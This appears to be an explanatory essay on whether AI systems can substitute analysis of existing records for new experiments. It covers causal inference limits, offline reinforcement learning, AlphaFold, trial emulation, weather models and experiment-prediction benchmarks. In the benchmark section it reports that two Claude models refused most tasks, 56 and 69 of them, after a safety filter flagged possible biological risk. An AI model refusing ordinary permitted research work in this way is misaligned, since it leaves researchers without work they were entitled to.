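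Reed's argument is strongest for tasks that depend on what other people want or do. It is weaker in physics and chemistry, where known laws can sometimes be used to generate realistic practice problems. Reed also considers whether an AI could develop a very good learning method in the datacenter and then pick up other skills quickly once it left. He doubts that it could tell a good method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems. Human history is some evidence against him, because our ancestors evolved without having to design rockets, and their descendants still learned to do it.

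Even if AI needs practice in each field, it might not need long. Thousands of companies could use the same system at once, and if customers agreed to share their data, the developer could combine what every copy learned. Reed still expects the process to be slow and expensive. He also admits that he would like his conclusion to be true, and tells readers to discount it for that reason.

### Learning from experience instead of human records

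David Silver led the work on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the high-quality human data that could improve a strong AI system. They also argue that an AI that imitates people can't be expected to make discoveries that no person has made. So they want AI systems to learn by acting and observing the results.

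Their example from mathematics is AlphaProof. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more, using a program to check that each step was valid. It later reached medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton use the history of science to argue that reasoning alone isn't enough. An AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their ideas. They write that without contact with the world, even a sophisticated AI would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

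This is a good argument against copying how people think, but a weaker one against reusing their measurements. Kepler used Tycho Brahe's observations but rejected his belief that the Sun went around the Earth. An AI that reads experimental records can likewise use the data and reject the conclusions.

"Experience" can also come from a computer instead of slow physical experiments. AlphaProof gained all of its experience this way, and Silver and Sutton suggest that an AI looking for stronger materials could learn partly from a materials simulator. They also want AI systems to build world models and correct them as real results come in. But they concede that earlier systems trained in simulators failed to move from games and other closed problems to open-ended real-world ones. They also say that a new drug will still need real trials, and that the time such trials take may put "a natural brake"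 on how fast AI can improve itself.

In *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, Harris (2025) reports that two physicists described the practical difficulty on a panel with Silver. Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad said that an AI could in principle learn by trial and error to control the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider, but one error could melt the pipe that the protons travel through. Kyle Cranmer said that reinforcement learning works well when experiments are fast and almost free, whereas every experiment on a physical system takes time and money. Silver agreed that AI should learn by trial and error only where mistakes are small.

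Silver now has a financial stake in the idea. He founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company aiming to build a system that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, according to Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by one of the company's investors.

### Fewer rounds of experiments

Kelly himself expected a superhuman AI to speed up science, just not overnight. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and once worked as a biologist, tries to estimate how much faster science would go. He thinks such an AI would neither transform the world in days nor be nearly useless for lack of data. He asks how much a given task benefits from extra intelligence. An air force with no spare planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for cells to grow may gain little from better ideas.

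Amodei lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent system:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells, animals and machines take time to respond
- missing data, as in particle physics, where theorists have many ideas and too few measurements to choose between them
- complexity, because nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead
- human constraints, such as laws and people's habits
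- the laws of physics

He thinks intelligence can loosen some of these limits over time. A clever researcher might replace an animal experiment with a quicker one on cells, or build an instrument to collect the missing data.

He forecasts that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that biologists could make such discoveries at least ten times as often if the field had many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck or long searches. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit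 genes.

CRISPR is good evidence that important ideas can go unnoticed in existing knowledge. But a list of famous successes leaves out the ideas that looked just as promising and failed in the laboratory. Researchers may also succeed repeatedly because early success brings them better equipment and more staff. Amodei calls his predictions guesses and expects many of the details to be wrong.

He doesn't expect AI to make these discoveries by analyzing old data alone. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and has robots or people carry them out. He thinks every project needs some minimum number of rounds of experiments, one after another, so he doubts that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in a single year. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, with many projects running in parallel.

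Suppose a project takes ten rounds, each with three months of thinking and three months of testing:

| | Rounds | Time per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 10 | 6 months | 60 months |
| AI that thinks instantly | 10 | 3 months | 30 months |
| AI that thinks instantly and chooses better tests | 3 | 3 months | 9 months |

Instant thinking only halves the time. Needing fewer rounds of experiments saves more. Amodei's view overlaps here with Yudkowsky and Soares's list of ways to avoid a test, and they differ mainly over how few rounds are possible.

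Amodei applies the same reasoning to clinical trials. Trials are slow partly because most new drugs work only slightly better than existing treatments, so researchers need many patients to detect the difference. A drug with a large effect can get through trials faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been possible. He also hopes that better tests on cells and animals, or even simulations, will predict human results well enough to reduce the number of trials. Someone would still have to compare those predictions with what happens in patients.

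Some companies are betting that new experiments will remain valuable. Periodic Labs, founded in 2025 by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, is building automated laboratories in which AI systems can test their own ideas. The company argues that the best models have already used up the internet's limited supply of text, and that laboratories can produce data available nowhere else, including the failed results that scientists seldom publish.

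Periodic Labs has a stake in this argument, since it raised $300 million to build such laboratories and would lose much of its advantage if old data were enough. The investment shows that the founders and their backers take the need for new data seriously, but not that they are right. Amodei's forecast also depends on such laboratories, because an AI with hundreds of promising ideas would need enough equipment to test them at the same time.

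## What existing records can and cannot settle

Periodic Labs is paying for new measurements because its founders think the existing ones are exhausted, while Yudkowsky and Soares think people have used only part of the information in them. How much more can be learned from existing data depends partly on whether it came from observing a system or from changing it.

### One table, two explanations

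Suppose an engineer inspects 100 used battery cells. X means that a cell runs hot, and Y means that its electrodes are damaged.

| | Damaged (Y) | Undamaged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot (X) | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Cool | 10 | 40 | 50 |

Half of the cells run hot. Damage occurs in 80% of the hot cells and 20% of the cool ones, so half of all the cells are damaged. An engineer wants to know how many would be damaged if all of them ran hot.

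Heating every cell will damage 80% of them if heat causes the damage, but the share damaged will stay at 50% if the damage causes the heat. Both explanations produce the same table. Under the second, half of the cells become damaged for some other reason, and then 80% of the damaged cells and 20% of the undamaged ones run hot, which again gives 40, 10, 10 and 40. Inspecting a million more cells would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't help the engineer choose between the explanations, whereas heating a random selection of cells would.

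Even if the engineer allows for a hidden third factor that causes both heat and damage, the table still limits the possible results of heating every cell. The 50 cells that were already hot would stay as they are, with 40 of them damaged. Nobody knows what would happen to the 50 cool cells, so the total damaged could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. That range is too wide for most engineering decisions.

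Elias Bareinboim and three colleagues proved a general version of this result in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2022). The hierarchy, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has three levels of question: what someone will see, what will happen if they intervene, and what would have happened if they had acted differently. *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) gives a hospital example. Records show that patients in intensive care die more often than other patients, but not whether sending more people there would raise or lower the number of deaths.

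According to the summary in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), the theorem is that for almost all causal models, observations alone don't determine the answers to the other two kinds of question. "Almost all" here has a technical meaning, which is that exceptions exist, but the chance of getting one by picking a model's probabilities at random is zero.

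The theorem applies to a reasoner who has only the data and no knowledge of how the system works. If the engineer's logs show that the cells ran hot for weeks before any damage appeared, the damage can't have caused the heat, although a third factor could still have caused both. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) belongs to a branch of statistics concerned with which assumptions let a researcher calculate the effect of an intervention nobody has made. These calculations matter most where an experiment would be unethical, such as deliberately causing stress in pregnant women.

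An AI that had read all of physics and chemistry could draw on many such assumptions, so it wouldn't need a new experiment for every causal question. But much of the knowledge that let it skip an experiment would come from other people's interventions.

### Coverage

The theorem does not apply to experimental records when the question is about the interventions they contain. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) that the experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional even if a language model only read the paper and didn't write it.

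The usefulness of existing records then depends on which conditions they cover. An old experiment may have heated one type of cell to one temperature, while the battery maker needs to know about another type at another temperature. The 100 candidate additives alone make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, even with each additive at a single dose. No archive will contain more than a small fraction of these combinations.

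Researchers in reinforcement learning have a precise version of this condition, for systems that must learn from a log of past actions without trying anything themselves. They compare how often a proposed strategy would take each action in each situation with how often that combination appears in the log. The largest ratio is

*C* = max *d*(*s*, *a*) ÷ *μ*(*s*, *a*),

where *d* is the share of the strategy's steps in which it takes action *a* in situation *s*, and *μ* is the share of the log with the same combination. Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, showed that a cautious algorithm, one that distrusts actions it has rarely seen, can compete with any strategy for which *C* is finite. With *n* records, its error shrinks roughly in proportion to √(*C*/*n*).

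A log of 10,000 battery tests might include additive 37 in 1% of them. A strategy that uses additive 37 half the time would use it 50 times as often as the log does (0.5 ÷ 0.01). For judging that strategy, the 10,000 old tests are about as informative as 200 tests made by following it. If additive 37 isn't in the log, this ratio is infinite, and adding more tests of other additives doesn't help.

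This calculation treats every additive as unrelated to the others, which is too pessimistic when someone knows how the cases are connected. If a chemist knows that a cell's wear rises with temperature along a curve with two unknown constants, accurate tests at two temperatures are enough to predict the wear at all the others. Similarly, Kepler's laws let astronomers use Tycho Brahe's records of Mars to work out where it would be in 1700, long after his observations ended. Someone who knows more about a subject can therefore predict more cases from the same records, which is the best reason to think that a more capable AI could get more out of them. The AI could also go wrong by assuming a connection that doesn't exist, for instance that similar electrolytes always perform similarly.

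### Learning how to experiment

Records of experiments can also teach a system how to run its own. Lampinen and colleagues built a simulated system of five linked quantities, A to E, and changed the links in every episode. An expert program altered each quantity in turn to see which others changed, then used the results to maximize one chosen quantity. The researchers trained an AI agent purely to imitate records of the expert program.

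D did not affect E in any of those records, even indirectly. The researchers then tested the agent on systems in which D had the strongest influence on E. The agent ran its own experiments, found the new link and came close to the best possible score. Its choices matched the ideal strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever change had moved the target most. Further tests showed that the agent had to intervene in the new system rather than just watch it.

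The team also gave text puzzles to Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. The objects in the puzzles differed in color, shape and texture, and only one of these properties mattered. The team first gave it four worked examples in which the property that mattered was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could then solve puzzles in which the third property mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

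These were tiny systems without feedback loops, so the results may not carry over to a cell or a battery. But they undermine the claim that a model trained on text can never learn to investigate causes. Such a model would help the battery maker choose and interpret tests. That supports the weak claim but not the strong one, because the agent learned about D and E from its own experiments.

### Fish oil and folded proteins

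In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, formed a medical hypothesis by reading papers that nobody had connected. In Raynaud's disease, small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. One group of papers reported that patients tended to have thick blood, sticky platelets and vessels that tightened too easily. Another group reported that fish oil improved all three. The two groups hardly ever cited each other. Swanson, who wasn't a doctor and ran no experiments, suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

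The papers Swanson read gave him good reason to want a trial of fish oil for Raynaud's, but they couldn't show whether it would work or for which patients. Thick blood might have been a side effect of the disease rather than a cause of the attacks, in which case thinning it would have done little good. A small controlled trial published in 1989 found that fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not in those who had it because of another disease.

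Researchers have since automated this kind of search. In *Learning Scientific Trajectories to Predict Future Biomedical Discoveries* (2026), Chang, Ondov and colleagues sorted about three million published conclusions into 407 groups by meaning, estimated where each group was heading, and turned those estimates back into sentences that served as hypotheses. They hid all later papers from the system, then checked its hypotheses against them. The pairs of biomedical terms it proposed appeared in later papers more often than pairs proposed by five other methods.

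A hypothesis that appears in a later paper isn't necessarily useful, or even true. *Hakken* (2026), which describes a similar system tested with a 2020 cutoff, explains that researchers can count the predictions that later papers confirm but can't reliably count the false ones. A link that no paper mentions may be wrong, or nobody may have looked for it yet. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a model can make only a limited number of discoveries for each plausible falsehood it produces. Someone then has to separate the discoveries from the falsehoods, often in a laboratory.

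AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is a much bigger success. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. The 2020 version of AlphaFold was trained on about 170,000 laboratory-solved structures from the Protein Data Bank, an archive that scientists had been filling since 1971. It also used large databases of protein sequences whose shapes nobody had measured. These sequences help because two positions in a protein that tend to change together from species to species probably touch in the folded shape.

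In a blind contest that year, the organizers gave competitors the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories had worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold's predictions of the proteins' backbones were typically off by about the width of an atom. Afterward, biologists could get a good structure for many proteins in minutes without measuring it.

AlphaFold is strong evidence that old results can replace new experiments, but it drew on 170,000 known protein structures. These were all the same kind of result, recorded in a standard format, unlike the battery papers that Hong and colleagues found impossible to compare. AlphaFold was still substantially less accurate for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives, according to Jumper and colleagues (2021), who built it. A field without such an archive would need years of measurements before it could save time this way.

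### Can medical records replace trials?

Medical researchers can check observations against interventions, because the same drug often has both routine records and randomized trials. Trial participants are assigned the drug at random, whereas doctors in ordinary care choose who gets it. They may give a newer drug to sicker patients, which makes the drug look worse than it is.

The RCT-DUPLICATE project tried to reproduce 32 randomized trials using American insurance claims. For each trial, the researchers looked for patients in the claims who would have qualified, compared those who had started each treatment, and adjusted for differences in their recorded health. According to *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials and Their Non-Randomized Emulations*, the claims came from two commercial databases and Medicare, the US health program for older people. The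 researchers chose trials that mattered to regulators and whose treatments and main outcomes they could find in claims.

The project's main results, published in *JAMA* in 2023, showed a Pearson correlation of 0.82 between the effect sizes found in the trials and those found in the claims. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the researchers could imitate closely, but only 0.53 for the other 16.

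The later analysis traced much of the disagreement to three features of the trials. Some started treatment in a hospital, where insurance claims don't show which drugs a patient receives. Some made patients stop their earlier drugs, which doctors don't normally do. Others tested slow-acting drugs that patients in ordinary care often stop taking too soon. In all three cases, the disagreement arose largely because the claims didn't contain the treatment that the trial had tested.

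Broader comparisons are less encouraging. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* covers 106 pairs of trials and imitations and finds only moderate agreement. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, an analysis of 29 earlier reviews, finds that observational studies and trials agree well on average, but that in 17.6% of comparisons they differed significantly and found effects in opposite directions. A doctor can't tell from the average whether the comparison for a particular drug is among that 17.6%.

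Good records can still make some trials unnecessary. The RCT-DUPLICATE results suggest that researchers can partly tell in advance which ones by checking whether the records contain the right patients and treatments. Skipping a trial would be riskier for a new drug, because there are no records of its ordinary use.

### Forecasting storms that are missing from the data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether an AI weather model can forecast tropical cyclones stronger than any in its training data. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025), they trained one version of FourCastNet, which learns to forecast from past weather, on data from 1979 to 2015. They trained another on the same data without tropical cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-point scale. The two versions were about equally accurate for global weather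 in general, but the one trained without strong cyclones couldn't accurately forecast Category 5 storms. According to *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), the study concluded that such models can't extrapolate from weaker events.

This is worrying for anyone who relies on average accuracy, because a user who checked the second version only on ordinary weather would have had no reason to distrust it until a dangerous storm arrived.

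The researchers also trained a version of the model without strong cyclones from just one ocean basin. It still had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. In a related study of the 2024 Dubai floods, GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, forecast the rainfall eight days ahead, although the amount was twice the highest in its training data for that region. The researchers attributed this to what GraphCast had learned from similar storms in other parts of the world.

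Newer AI models do well on cyclones when their training data include strong ones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compares three leading models on 178 cyclones. It found that the two AI models in operational use beat the European weather center's conventional forecasts by more near cyclones than over the world as a whole. But it notes that earlier evaluations found serious weaknesses in AI forecasts of record-breaking weather, which by definition goes beyond what the data contain. Conventional models have an advantage in forecasting such weather because they use the laws of physics, which also apply to storms that nobody has seen.

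At least one learned model has gone beyond its training data. *Generated storm lifecycles* describes StormGen, a system that generates complete rainstorms. When its developers withheld the most extreme storms from training, StormGen still produced many storms in the excluded range. Generating a plausible extreme storm is easier than forecasting a particular one, and the developers needed the withheld storms to check the result. Still, the result suggests that not every system that learns from data fails as FourCastNet did.

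### Models that have read only old books

If old records contain later discoveries, a model trained only on those records should be able to make some of them. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version in which a committee chooses a breakthrough that the developers don't know about in advance.

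Early attempts have mostly failed. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that draws on reporting by *Nature*, describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla told it about phenomena that scientists of the time could observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea of light quanta. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator, an important step toward general relativity. Most of the model's answers only imitated the language of old physics books.

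In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model trained on English text from before 1931. They suggest testing it on later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935, but haven't reported results for those. They did test whether it could write programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, after seeing a few examples. It managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In the best case, they gave it a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

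A success wouldn't necessarily prove much, because modern facts get into the training data through misdated books and later footnotes. The 1930 model learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and something about how the Second World War ended. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, did more to prevent this. They removed library stamps and web addresses from their texts, and when they trained the model to answer questions, they allowed only answers that used words from the old source passage or a short list of common words. A fair test of discovery would need a model that has general ability and lacks knowledge of later events, and they tested for both.

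The failures don't prove much either, because the models are so weak. Luo and colleagues tested them on hard school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%. A model trained on pre-1900 text scored 23.9%, Luo and colleagues' own model scored 27.9% and the 1930 model scored 35.6%, while a small modern model scored 51.6%. Some of the questions involve things nobody knew at the time, but when Levine and colleagues removed such questions from their own tests, the gap with a matching modern model closed by only about half. They also found that models learn far less from badly scanned books than from accurate copies. Their texts are also mostly in English, while Einstein and many of the people he built on wrote in German.

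A model that struggles with school science was unlikely to discover general relativity, however much evidence the libraries of 1911 contained. Einstein's own work is better evidence of whether existing records were enough, since he needed no new experiment to finish the theory. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that Einstein had too little data to reach his theory by spotting statistical patterns and had to leap to new assumptions. Zahavy thinks today's language models can't do this, although they could plausibly work out the consequences afterward. If he is right, the theory required new ideas rather than more measurements, and an AI that could make such leaps might get much more from existing data. However, he argues from a single historical case, which doesn't establish that language models can never make such a leap.

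Two attempts to recover Newton's law of gravity, both with plenty of orbits to learn from, show how much the result depends on the learner. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues trained a model on the orbits of many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's law. According to 张, the model produced a different, incorrect law for each system. In *Rediscovering Orbital Mechanics with Machine Learning* (2022), Lemos and colleagues used 30 years of data on the real solar system and recovered Newton's law, along with the masses of the planets and moons. Unlike the first model, their system assumed from the start that the same law applied to every orbit, because the force was taken to work the same way in every place and direction. It also had other physics built in, including two of Newton's laws of motion.

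Researchers can avoid the weakness of old-text models by using a modern model with a more recent cutoff. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes systems that propose research questions from the astronomy literature up to 2010, 2015, 2020 or 2024. The underlying language model's training data ended in June 2024, so it could have included findings made after the first three dates but not after the last. Astronomers later answered 14.7% of one system's questions from the earlier periods and 16.0% of those from the last, so memorization doesn't seem to explain its performance. However, the questions were broad, and later papers addressed the topics of more than 90% of them. This suggests that the system could identify what interested astronomers, who still had to find the answers themselves.

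## How well AI predicts the results of laboratory experiments

Even when an AI proposes good research questions, people still have to do the measuring. To replace an experiment, the AI has to predict its result reliably enough that people can act on the prediction.

Early signs that language models might predict experimental results came from neuroscience. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues introduced BrainBench, a test of whether a model can tell the real abstracts of neuroscience papers from altered ones.

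However, recognizing the right answer is easier than producing it. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) repeated multiple-choice questions about experiments without the options, and nearly every model did worse. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that BrainBench and similar tests mostly allow a model a single reply and no tools, so they measure what it already knows but not what it could find out.

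### Ranking experiments with hidden results

Tu and colleagues built a benchmark for AI agents, models that can use tools and work through many steps on their own. Each task describes a set of real experiments, including the materials, the conditions and how the laboratory measured the result. The agent has to rank the experiments from lowest result to highest, but does not have to predict the values. It has up to eight hours, a computer with a graphics processor and web search, and it can install any scientific software. A separate program holds the measured results and scores the ranking by Spearman correlation, so random rankings average 0.

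The team built 100 public tasks from 85 papers in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine published between January 2025 and August 2026. Because an agent might find these papers online, the team removed identifying details and told agents not to look up the original studies. They also made 16 private tasks from unpublished experiments on antibodies, chemical reactions and battery electrolytes.

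Tu and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, software and effort setting. They adjusted the scores because the combinations did not all complete the same tasks. On the public tasks, adjusted scores ranged from 0.227 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max to 0.478 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude's score is based on only 44 tasks because it refused the rest. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 and scored 0.431 at medium effort.

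In a typical run, the agent put 64% of pairs of experiments in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment it ranked highest had the highest result 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the configuration, compared with 16% for guessing. Rankings this accurate are useful for deciding what to test first, but the agent's top choice would still need a test.

Twelve of the thirteen configurations ranked the unpublished experiments in the private tasks better than chance, which shows that the agents weren't just finding or remembering published answers. But their accuracy depended heavily on what the laboratory had measured. In two of the tasks, chemists had dissolved the same lithium salt in various solvents. Every configuration scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when ranking the solutions by how well they conducted ions. When the agents ranked them by the range of voltages each could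 withstand, the scores ranged from −0.55 to 0.07 and averaged about −0.35, which is worse than random.

### Calculating the wrong quantity

In one public task, the agent has to rank eight fluorescent, boron-containing molecules by the share of absorbed light that they re-emit. All thirteen configurations attempted this with quantum-chemical calculations that took 4.7 to 8 hours.

A molecule that has absorbed light can emit it or lose the energy in other ways, and its efficiency depends on which happens faster. Four runs ranked the molecules mainly by how strongly they emit light, and scored between −0.50 and 0.17. Five runs ranked them by the other ways they lose energy, and scored between 0.55 and 0.88. Both groups did demanding calculations, but emission strength didn't determine which molecules were more efficient.

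The same mistake appeared in a task about 271 hydrogels, soft materials that hold a lot of water. The laboratory had measured the force needed to pull each one off glass. One agent scored −0.38 with a plausible method, calculating how strongly the gels' ingredients stick to silica, the main component of glass. The measured force varied with the gels' overall composition, and all ten runs that scored above 0.5 got the directions of the four strongest trends right.

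Choosing the wrong quantity also helps explain why longer calculations achieved so little. Tu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at medium and maximum effort. At maximum effort, it typically worked 4.8 times as long on the same task and cost 5.3 times as much, but scored 0.409, compared with 0.431 at medium effort. The drop could easily be due to chance, but the results make an improvement of more than about 0.03 unlikely. The longer runs usually produced a complete ranking about a quarter of the way through, and that ranking was already as accurate as the final one. In 317 runs across all configurations, the model changed its first complete ranking before submitting it, but on average these changes barely improved accuracy.

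These results are evidence that today's models can't replace measurements by thinking for longer, but they don't show that a more capable model would fail. Six of the 13 configurations scored between 0.393 and 0.478 and the other seven between 0.227 and 0.315, so the choice of model affected the scores even though extra time didn't. A better model might identify which quantity matters before it starts calculating.

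The agents also shared many of their mistakes. On an average task, the rankings of two configurations correlated at 0.52 with each other but only 0.33 with the measurements. One reason is that agents too often assumed that a result rises or falls steadily with temperature, concentration or some other condition. Where the experimenters varied such a condition, about a quarter of the agents' rankings followed it almost perfectly, compared with 11% of the measured rankings.

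Averaging the configurations' rankings improved the score by 0.081 over a typical submission. Averaging canceled errors that differed between agents but kept the ones they shared. Agents tended to be more accurate on tasks where they agreed, but there were serious exceptions. On one cancer task, eleven configurations agreed at 0.90, but their average score was only 0.27. A laboratory that consults several AI systems therefore can't treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

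### What the benchmark leaves out

Tu and colleagues chose the public tasks partly by how difficult they were for GPT-6 Astra in trial runs. They also avoided experiments whose results simply rise or fall with one condition, since agents could score well by extending the trend. The public scores therefore don't estimate how well an agent would do on typical laboratory work, where some results follow obvious trends.

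The team avoided groups of experiments with nearly equal results, because measurement error could have determined their order. This probably also made the tasks easier, but small differences often matter in practice, as they did in Wang and colleagues' search for battery additives.

The team didn't use any model's score to choose the experiments for the private tasks. The eleven configurations that completed at least nine of these tasks averaged between 0.206 and 0.405, no better than on the public tasks. This suggests that selection for difficulty wasn't the main reason for the low public scores, although 16 tasks from four series of experiments are too few to be sure.

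Refusals make some comparisons unreliable. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 56 of the public tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 refused 69, each time because a safety filter flagged a possible biological risk. Most of the tasks they completed were in materials science, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they could predict the results of biology experiments without the filter.

The rules against cheating matter most for whether old records can replace experiments, because they forbade agents to use results from experiments of the same type or to fit a statistical model to such results. A real laboratory would start with those records, as Wang and colleagues did with their own additive tests. The benchmark measures prediction from general knowledge, less closely related literature and calculation, so it probably understates how well the same agents could predict with a good set of related results.

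### Knowing which results are predictable

A model's low score is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would do. Sehwag and colleagues tested both AI models and people on 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, taken from papers published after March 2025. Some questions were multiple choice, some asked for a written prediction, and others asked for a number that had to fall within an acceptable range. The models could not search the web.

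Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly. Human experts, three-quarters of whom had doctorates, answered questions in their own specialties and got about 20% right overall, but only about 9% in chemistry. The models are older than those Tu and colleagues tested, so newer ones may do better, but the human scores show that these results were hard for experts to predict too.

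Accuracy rose by about 3% on average when experts supplied relevant background facts, mostly from earlier studies. Even supplying facts the models had already learned helped. But when the models wrote their own background notes, most did worse than with no notes. Like the agents that calculated the wrong quantity, they seem to have had trouble identifying what was relevant.

The experts were much better than the models at knowing when they could trust a prediction. Sehwag and colleagues asked both to rate how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Experts got about 5% of answers right on the questions they rated least predictable and about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models got about 20% right whether they rated a result as predictable or not, and their stated confidence was no better a guide to whether they were right.

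Researchers call this match between confidence and accuracy calibration, and a laboratory needs it to decide which experiments it can safely skip. Suppose an expert and a model each predict 100 results and get 20 right, and each marks 15 predictions as the most reliable:

| | Expert | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Right among the 15 most reliable | 12 (80%) | 3 (20%) |
| Right among the other 85 | 8 (9%) | 17 (20%) |
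| Right overall | 20 | 20 |

If the laboratory skips the 15 experiments that the expert marked as most reliable, it accepts three false results, compared with twelve if it relies on the model's choices. The expert and the model are equally accurate overall, but only the expert's predictions give the laboratory a sensible way to choose which experiments to skip.

How reliable a prediction needs to be depends on the cost of being wrong. If *p* is the probability that the prediction is right, *L* is the cost of a mistake and *T* is the cost of a test that would prevent it, skipping the test makes sense when

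(1 − *p*) × *L* < *T*.

If a test costs a quarter as much as a mistake, a prediction has to be more than 75% reliable to replace the test, so the laboratory could rely on the expert's best predictions. If the test costs a tenth as much, the prediction has to be more than 90% reliable, and even the expert's best predictions aren't good enough. A battery maker can therefore use a rough prediction to discard one of 100 additives but should still test the final battery. Wrongly discarding an additive costs little when there are other good ones, whereas selling a faulty battery could cost far more than testing it.

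Even the experts could have skipped only a minority of these experiments. They were right about 20% of the time overall and at least roughly 5% of the time at every rating, so the group where they were 80% right can have included no more than about a fifth of the questions.

A laboratory could also have experts pick the questions they consider predictable and let an AI answer those. The models were more accurate on the questions that experts considered predictable, even though the models couldn't identify those questions themselves. The experts would have to review each proposed experiment, but this would usually take much less time than running it.

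Newer agents also seem poorly calibrated. In the benchmark by Tu and colleagues, 63 reports included an estimate of how well the submitted ranking would score. The median estimate was 0.61, while the median score was 0.49, and rankings with higher estimates scored hardly any better than the rest. These reports may not be typical, because agents volunteered estimates in only a small fraction of runs. Agents can also be underconfident. In a task about how a strain sensor behaves at different temperatures, Claude Opus 5.5 reported low confidence in its answer but scored 0.978.

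### Predicting how cells respond to genetic changes

Biologists have studied outcome prediction in more depth for experiments in which they switch a gene off or turn it up, then measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. The results can help them understand diseases and find targets for drugs. But about 19,000 genes form more than 180 million possible pairs, far too many to test in a laboratory.

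Developers have trained large models on data from millions of cells, hoping the models would learn how genes affect one another. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five of these models and two other deep-learning systems with much simpler methods.

They began with an experiment in which researchers had turned up 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single-gene results and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. For comparison, the team used a formula that adds the separate effects of the two genes:

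activity with A and B = activity with A + activity with B − activity in untreated cells.

If another gene has an activity of 5 in untreated cells, 7 when A is turned up and 6 when B is, the formula predicts 8 when both are. It assumes A and B never strengthen or block each other's effects, which is biologically unrealistic. All seven systems still made substantially larger errors than the formula.

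Predictions would be most valuable for gene pairs that have surprising effects together, since biologists can already estimate the others by adding the two genes' separate effects. None of the models found the surprising pairs better than a method that always predicted no change, and they rarely identified pairs whose combined effect was stronger than the sum.

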